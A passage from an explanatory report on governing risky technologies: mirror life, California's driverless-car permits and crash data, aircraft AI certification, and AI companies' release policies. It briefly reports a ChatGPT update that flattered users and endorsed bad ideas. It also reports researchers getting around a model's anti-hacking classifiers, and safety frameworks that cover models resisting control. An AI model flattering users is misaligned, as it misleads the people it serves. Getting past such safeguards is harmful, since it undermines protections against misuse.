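Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks the discussion is far ahead of the science. Zhu (2025) reports that his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. The group has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, and is still years from finishing. Nobody can yet assemble even a natural self-replicating cell from its parts. Adamala and colleagues agree that mirror life is probably at least a decade away, so the two sides disagree more about what to do until then than about the timing.

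Zhu also questions the biology. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more than that of proteins, so the immune system might recognise a whole mirror bacterium better than it recognises an isolated mirror protein. The objection is serious because most of the laboratory evidence comes from isolated molecules.

Others doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough to eat. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a modelling study that found the bacteria would struggle to survive in the wild without mirror nutrients or a new way of feeding. If that is correct, a global invasion is much less likely. But the result depends on how many nutrients without handedness are available, and bacteria that would starve in the sea might still find enough inside an animal.

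Zhu suggests waiting until someone first assembles a natural self-replicating cell from biological parts, instead of imposing a moratorium on early research. Building a mirror cell would be much harder, so governments would still have time to write rules after that checkpoint. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject this kind of adaptive approach. They argue that there are few reliable warning signs, and that it might already be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds.

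Zhu's checkpoint would be a fairly clear warning if the laboratory that reached it published the result. But waiting until then to begin negotiating is risky, since treaties and laws can take many years and nobody knows how long the remaining steps would take. Governments could agree now to ban mirror organisms and use the checkpoint to decide when to tighten controls on the technology leading to them.

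The dispute is sharpest over mirror ribosomes. Adamala would stop short of making them because she thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell is fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build them because they could speed up the production of mirror drugs. A restriction would hurt his laboratory, though several of the scientists who issued the warning gave up work of their own.

### What scientific and international bodies recommend

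Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposes a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology exists.

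The World Health Organization has been more reserved. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes a plausible risk of catastrophe and few foreseeable benefits, but proposes no ban and refers governments to WHO's general guidance on risky research. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, have jointly stated that mirror organisms should never be created.

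These recommendations and pledges cannot legally stop a laboratory, but they may be enough for now. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is currently trying to make mirror bacteria. Funders such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have ruled out paying for it. As in 1974, few laboratories have the skills, and most depend on outside money.

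But a ban on mirror life would have to last much longer than the 1974 pause, while the necessary skills spread and became cheaper. It would also have to bind governments that might want a weapon. Adamala and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects others are trying to.

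### Evidence about something nobody has made

Rowe and Martin could test their fear directly because polyoma was already common in mice, so an escape from the laboratory would have changed little. The equivalent experiment with mirror bacteria would create the danger it was meant to measure, so the evidence for or against a restriction has to be indirect.

Some of the evidence can be quite good, because the two forms of life are symmetrical. A mirror bacterium surrounded by natural food has the same problem as a natural bacterium surrounded by mirror food. *Microbial Primer*, a scientific introduction to mirror bacteria, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to see how well they survive and adapt. Researchers can also expose immune cells to mirror proteins and glycans, which would test Zhu's objection without making anything that can reproduce. People born without certain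 immune defences provide another clue, since microbes that are harmless to most people can kill them.

Each of these tests covers only one step of the argument. For a global catastrophe to happen, someone would have to build the bacterium, and it would then have to escape, feed, evade immune systems and spread. Strong evidence against any one of the later steps would greatly reduce the danger, but even evidence for all of them would leave some doubt about how a complete organism would behave. It would help if scientists on both sides agreed in advance which results would change their minds, especially because many of the experts who assessed the risk were brought in by people who were already worried.

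Restrictions that would sacrifice more benefits should also require stronger evidence. Banning mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, since WHO expects that chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways. A plausible argument that nobody has managed to refute is probably enough to justify that ban. Banning mirror ribosomes might delay useful drugs, so it needs better evidence that these ribosomes would bring scientists much closer to making a mirror organism.

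## Driverless cars: staged permits for software that was trained

Regulators can test driverless cars on a small scale, which nobody can safely do with mirror bacteria. In June 2022 California gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, the state's first permit to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. According to TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive*, Cruise could run 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10 pm and 6 am, and not in heavy rain or fog. Sixteen months later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. By early 2026 Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, was driving more than four million miles a week without drivers.

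### Why trained software is hard to certify

Programmers write conventional safety software as explicit instructions, and an inspector can trace each one to a requirement. Driverless cars also rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values. Engineers give the network recorded examples, such as labelled camera images, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a school bus, so an inspector has no rule to check.

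Regulators therefore have to rely more on testing, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a car might meet. Repairs are also less predictable, because engineers often fix a mistake by retraining the network with more examples, which changes values that other behaviours also depend on. Companies rerun old situations in simulation to check that an update has not made anything worse, but this finds only problems that appear in the situations they have collected.

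### California's permits

The US government does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a car turns out to be dangerous. Any gate before deployment is therefore up to the states. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers.

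California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules in April. A company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

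The mileage requirement can keep out only very bad systems. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury shows, with 95% confidence, only that the injury rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 80 times the human rate. The safety case and the limits on early service therefore have to provide most of the protection.

The DMV can suspend any of its permits. For deployment permits, it normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The 2026 rules also let it impose narrower restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a return to safety drivers. If the DMV suspends a permit, the company's CPUC authority lapses automatically. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, would let the commission's staff restore that authority once the DMV reinstates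 the permit and the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

Local officials have less power. They can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and companies must pass the order to their fleets within two minutes. Since July 2026 police have also been able to issue notices for traffic violations, which companies must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). From 2028 a new state law will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than half an hour, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). But cities cannot refuse a permit, and some local officials have asked the CPUC for that kind of control.

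The two state agencies can approve an expansion at different times. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that the DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory in 2025. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026, and the CPUC approved the application in August. The new territory includes the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, though Waymo said it would expand gradually.

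California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need a new approval. They include new areas, new types of road, new vehicle models, longer hours and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. Software updates are not on the list, so a company can replace much of the software that drives the car without a new approval, provided the car stays within its approved limits.

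### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation is the rule of three in exact form. If R is the chance that human drivers cover one mile without a death, n is the number of miles at which Rⁿ falls to 5%:

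R = 1 − 0.0000000109 = 0.9999999891

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the miles required to test their death rate. The same method requires only 3.9 million miles to test the rate of reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that difference at 95% confidence. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended limited pilots and rules designed to change as evidence came in. California's permits roughly follow that approach.

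A much safer fleet would need fewer miles to demonstrate its safety. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause an average of 6.3 deaths in 580 million miles. A fleet 80% safer would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer, which would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

### What Waymo's record shows

The largest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, used police crash reports and state mileage figures to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

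They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes were rare. They also found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

Waymo has since extended its comparison to more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which one can work out the approximate totals:

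| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark, so they are somewhat too narrow. The benchmark is hard to get right because people do not report every crash to the police and Waymo chooses where its cars drive. But the benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of about five to account for the whole reduction in injuries.

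Insurance claims provide a separate check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern safety aids. Waymo's advantage is therefore unlikely to come mainly from having newer vehicles.

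The evidence about deaths is much weaker. By the end of 2025, Waymo cars had driven about 171 million miles and been involved in two known fatal crashes. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another driver. Each crash killed one person, which gives a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 4.2, and the human rate is well inside it.

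One could reasonably leave out both crashes, since neither seems to have been Waymo's fault, but a fair comparison would then also leave out crashes that were not the human driver's fault, which would lower the human rate. Even with no deaths counted, 171 million miles rule out only rates above about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles.

At four million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles around July 2026. That distance alone does not show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, because RAND's calculation requires miles without deaths and uses a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo's record comes from urban roads that the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Its large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but is not a measurement of deaths.

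### Does an old record count for new software?

Waymo's 220 million miles combine many versions of its software, so there is much less evidence about any single version. A version in service for six weeks might drive 24 million miles. By RAND's figures, human drivers would cause about 18 reported injuries over that distance but only a quarter of a death on average. Waymo would probably notice if an update made injuries several times as common, but it could easily miss one that doubled the risk of death.

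So far, the updates do not seem to have made the cars less safe. An early study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and the figure over 220 million miles is 82%. This suggests that Waymo's way of developing and checking software works even as the software changes. But Downer's point about design stability applies here too. Past miles are weaker evidence of safety after a redesign, or a move from city streets to motorways, than after a small correction.

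Averages can also hide weaknesses in particular conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of matched crashes. It found that automated cars were less likely to crash than human drivers in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. That comparison pooled older systems from several companies, so it may not apply to Waymo's cars today.

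### Cruise in October 2023

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so the car moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

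Cruise staff met officials the next day. By then, more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. The staff played a video but did not mention the dragging, and the firm thought a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The law firm found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership and hostility towards them.

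The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day, and within days Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded to collisions, and its chief executive resigned. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. The next month General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

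The software fault was fairly easy to correct once engineers knew about it. The car had recorded what happened, so the failure was much easier to investigate than the Comet crashes. The weak point was that regulators depended on the company to tell them what had happened, as the FAA had depended on Boeing to explain MCAS. California could act quickly because it had kept the power to suspend a permit and because another agency had obtained the full video.

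### Waymo's recalls and investigations

A recall of driverless cars is often a software update. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. It had installed the fix months earlier. California can immediately suspend cars that are under an open recall of their driving system, but that power matters less if companies update their cars before announcing a recall.

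Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses, which American drivers must stop for when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. The Austin school district in Texas reported about twenty similar violations that school year, including several after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the problem. The NTSB began an investigation in January 2026, after further violations in Austin.

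No child was hurt in the reported violations, so this was a chance to learn before a serious accident. But Waymo's first fix did not work well enough, and people outside the company discovered this. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses picked up and dropped off children. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to force it to comply.

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's estimate could be right even if the car was going too fast, since a careful driver might have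 slowed down before any child appeared.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to respond. The cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and with so many lights out, the requests piled up. This was a common-cause failure, because every car ran the same software and relied on the same staff. A mistake in a software update could also reach the whole fleet within days, but so could the correction, much faster than engine makers can replace a faulty part.

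### Tesla

Waymo began with small areas, detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, including lasers that measure distance. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and sells its driving software to ordinary customers, who must supervise it. Tesla collects data from far more cars and kinds of road, which should help it find rare situations. But it relies on customers to notice mistakes in time, and people are bad at watching a machine that usually does the job well.

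In late 2025 Tesla said that cars using this software travelled about 5 million miles between major crashes, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Tesla's figure is for the software with a human who can take over, so it does not show how safe the software would be alone. Tesla's customers also drive newer cars than average, and may use the software on easier roads. Waymo's comparisons are stronger evidence because its cars have no driver and the human benchmark comes from the same areas. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

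Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. It began offering some rides without the employee in January 2026. Texas did not require a state permit when the service started. In California, where Tesla then had only a permit for testing with a driver, its ride service used human drivers.

Tesla has disclosed less than Waymo about its robotaxis. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but in the service's first months Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that researchers can calculate a crash rate from crash reports only for operators that also publish their mileage.

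Tesla has also told the CPUC that the limits on where and when its cars can drive may contain trade secrets. Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox also opposed new disclosure rules, arguing that the DMV already reviews these limits. The CPUC proposal would make the basic limits public for more types of permit, including permits for driverless pilots. That seems reasonable, because outsiders cannot judge a safety record without knowing where the cars drive.

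### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators are much more cautious about trained software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first plan for AI in 2020. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) describes how EASA began with guidance for systems that assist people, then added systems that work alongside them. Guidance for systems that act without human intervention was planned for 2028. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first detailed AI standards.

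EASA's guidance covers neural networks that engineers train and then freeze before flight, so the aircraft flies with the same network that the agency examined. Applicants must show that their training data represent the conditions the system will meet. They must also show that the system's behaviour is stable across all those conditions, including rare cases, which no finite set of tests can do when the range of inputs is large.

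Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that developers have fitted some trained systems into the ordinary approval process, but only where a failure would be no worse than "major", the class Boeing chose for MCAS. For systems whose failure would be more dangerous, the researchers looked at a way to surround the network with conventional software.

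One example is a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Engineers can calculate the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds in advance and store the answers in a table. For the full system, the table would take hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have only half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can learn to approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some answers wrong.

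The solution, called a safety net, is to run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the computer checks this short list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it. In simplified versions of the system, the best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. The network and the list together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

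The result matches the original table at every point the engineers checked, which is a much stronger guarantee than any number of test flights could give. But aircraft can be in positions between those points, and the table itself could be wrong. The horizontal version also assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. The tables for the full system are up to ten thousand times larger, so it is not yet clear that the method will work for them.

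The method also requires engineers to know the right answer for every situation in advance, which nobody does for city driving. Engineers could give the car a simple backup system that overrides the network and brings the car to a safe state, but the safe action depends on the situation. Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a collision, but in October 2023 the Cruise car did so with a woman trapped underneath.

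## Release decisions at AI companies, 2019 to 2026

A company needs a permit to run even one driverless car in California, but no American regulator has to approve a general-purpose AI model before the public can use it. AI companies have therefore mostly decided for themselves when to release their models and to whom.

### GPT-2 and iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research company, announced GPT-2, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, it could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so the company published only a small version, with 124 million adjustable values (called parameters or weights), and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

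OpenAI released the model in stages and decided for itself whether to go ahead with each one. Between releases it looked for misuse, and outside researchers tested how convincing people found the model's text and whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had little control over access to the full model, because in August two young computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

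A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, because anyone may have kept a copy. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved customers use it over the internet. It could then watch for misuse, cut off the people responsible and change the model for everyone at once. OpenAI came to call its approach iterative deployment, which meant releasing systems while they were still fairly weak, learning from what went wrong, and giving society time to adjust.

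Use revealed problems that developers had not predicted. OpenAI had worried mainly about political disinformation, but it reported in 2022 that people misused GPT-3 in many other ways, such as writing spam for dubious medical products. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI had released the update after good results from its own tests and a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update within days.

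That failure was easy to see and reverse. Iterative deployment is a much worse way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

### Thresholds, safeguards and a promise to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy to deal with dangers that its models did not yet pose. Anthropic (2026) describes the core of the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause. Anthropic called the sets AI Safety Levels, after the containment levels that biologists use for dangerous microbes. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and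 left the higher ones largely undefined until it knew more.

The company had to test often enough that a model could not cross a threshold between tests. It would test at least every three months, and whenever there had been a fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to identify a model that was still a sixfold increase away from becoming dangerous, so a model that passed should not become dangerous before the next test.

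The arithmetic was sound, but nobody could measure the sixfold safety buffer. After the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as having it reason step by step. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

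Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and raised the maximum interval between tests to six months. Instead of running fixed tests, the company now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests, and that the best tests changed too quickly to fix in advance. Those are good reasons, but the change replaced a rule that outsiders could check with a judgement by the company that wanted to release the model.

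In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established this. The safeguards included tighter security and separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says the policy forced it to develop better classifiers.

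Eight days before that launch, the company narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff. It reasoned that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing one. That may well be right, but the company was changing a standard it was about to have to meet, which Boeing cannot do with aircraft certification rules.

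### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group.

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful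 models are available by the time such studies finish.

The higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to meet. Security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of having them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, mentions another reason, which is that a company that has to pause when a model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to notice the crossing. Boeing had a similar incentive when it decided how serious a false activation of MCAS would be.

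The two researchers disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They had never thought the company was likely to pause. But they think that dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments, while a report in which the company admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies and use Anthropic as the excuse.

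It is better for a company to admit that it will not keep a promise than to go on making it. But every company in a close race can use Anthropic's argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. That is a strong reason to give someone other than the companies the power to refuse a release.

Some commitments to delay remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to holding back a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic will also hold back such a model if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it does not. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

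Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether a report justifies going ahead. If the case relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, must also approve. An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund say the company is still, in effect, "grading its own homework".

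Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One revision gave the Trust its power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Another narrowed the right to read the complete reports from all employees with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also covers models that manipulate people or resist control, and extends some safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company. Both companies leave themselves room to do less if other companies do less. OpenAI may relax its requirements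 if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind presents many of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, two months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic made its best-known decision to withhold a model. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

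Anthropic's written policy did not require this refusal. It had never included a formal threshold for cyberattacks, and version 3.0 had removed the earlier references to them. The July version still has no such threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a danger its policy did not cover, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy or held the company to it.

On 9 June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers to detect hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how they work. Like any gate, a classifier can block a harmless request or let a harmful one through. Many requests are ambiguous, because a programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it must both find it first. Anthropic therefore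 set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This annoyed users, but it meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to the model by all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

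The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

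Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, whose product was off the market. But others can repeat its comparison with named models, and the government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong. If the comparison is right, the order prevented little harm. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June.

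The government was also using export controls for something they weren't meant to do. They distinguish between Americans and foreigners, which has little to do with whether a model is safe. The FAA can order airlines to inspect one part or keep an aircraft closer to land, but this order included no such intermediate measure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

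Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, was. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Aviation has had agreed classes of failure for decades, though a company can still misclassify a failure, as happened with the 737 MAX.

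### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had voluntarily slowed down. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive part of building a model. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

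*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, so investors did not seem to expect the caution to cost the company much.

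Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

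The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Amodei has proposed that the law require one of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

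| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days (60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, a 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that time.

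All the estimates come from one model of how AI progress will speed up, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses how uncertain they are. The estimates measure only delay, and six weeks spent making weights harder to steal could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time.

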